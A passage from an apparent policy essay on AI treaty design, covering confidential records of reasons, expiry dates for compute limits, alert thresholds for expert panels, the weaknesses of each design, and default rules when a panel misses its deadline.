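All the combined designs need a written record of reasons like the one that let the EU courts find the errors on pitch and titanium dioxide. For biological weapons, a full public record might help the people the treaty is meant to stop. A treaty could publish a summary and give the complete record to experts from every member government, including rival ones. A company should see enough of the record to respond, though perhaps not the test questions.

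The numerical limit needs an expiry date based on how fast the measure is going out of date. A compute limit with a tenfold margin should lapse in under two years if the threefold-a-year estimate is right. Finke recommends a first phase of five years for a compute treaty, with a possible two-year extension. On the same estimate, the operations needed for a given ability would fall 243-fold over five years, so the limit has to expire much sooner than the treaty. Finke also warns that a known end date lets developers prepare for it and lobbyists target it. Governments can weaken these incentives by deciding in advance that the old limit stays in force, or automatically becomes stricter, until they agree on a new one.

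The panel needs a deadline, and the alert level must be low enough for it to finish before scores reach the dangerous level. If serious danger began at 75% on the protocol test and scores rose by 16 points a month, as OpenAI's did on hacking exercises in late 2025, a panel that took three months would need an alert at about 27%, which many harmless models would reach. A panel that took one month could set the alert at 59% and would have fewer models to examine.

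Each design also has a weakness. An open clause like Annex D's needs a matching clause to exclude models such as the weak one. If the number is a benchmark for other evidence, the treaty has to fix the test conditions, including how much time the model gets and whether testers have removed its safeguards. A presumption works below the cutoff only if somebody checks the models there, which could mean requiring developers to report any model they distil from one above it. A review needs more than one trigger, so that compute, a high test score or a serious incident can each start it. If a number defines the entry, the treaty needs inspectors who can add limits as they learn more. The UN had that power in Iraq, but no AI company or major government has yet offered it to anyone.

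Finally, the treaty has to specify what happens when the panel misses its deadline or cannot agree. Under the Stockholm Convention, a chemical stays off the list until there is a decision, so delay helps its makers. Under the AI Act, a provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its objection, so the provider cannot escape them through delay. The superintelligence draft uses both defaults. A refusal by either inspector stops a training run, but the head of the technical body can tighten the compute limits in an emergency for only thirty days. After that, the old limits return unless the United States and China both agree to the change.
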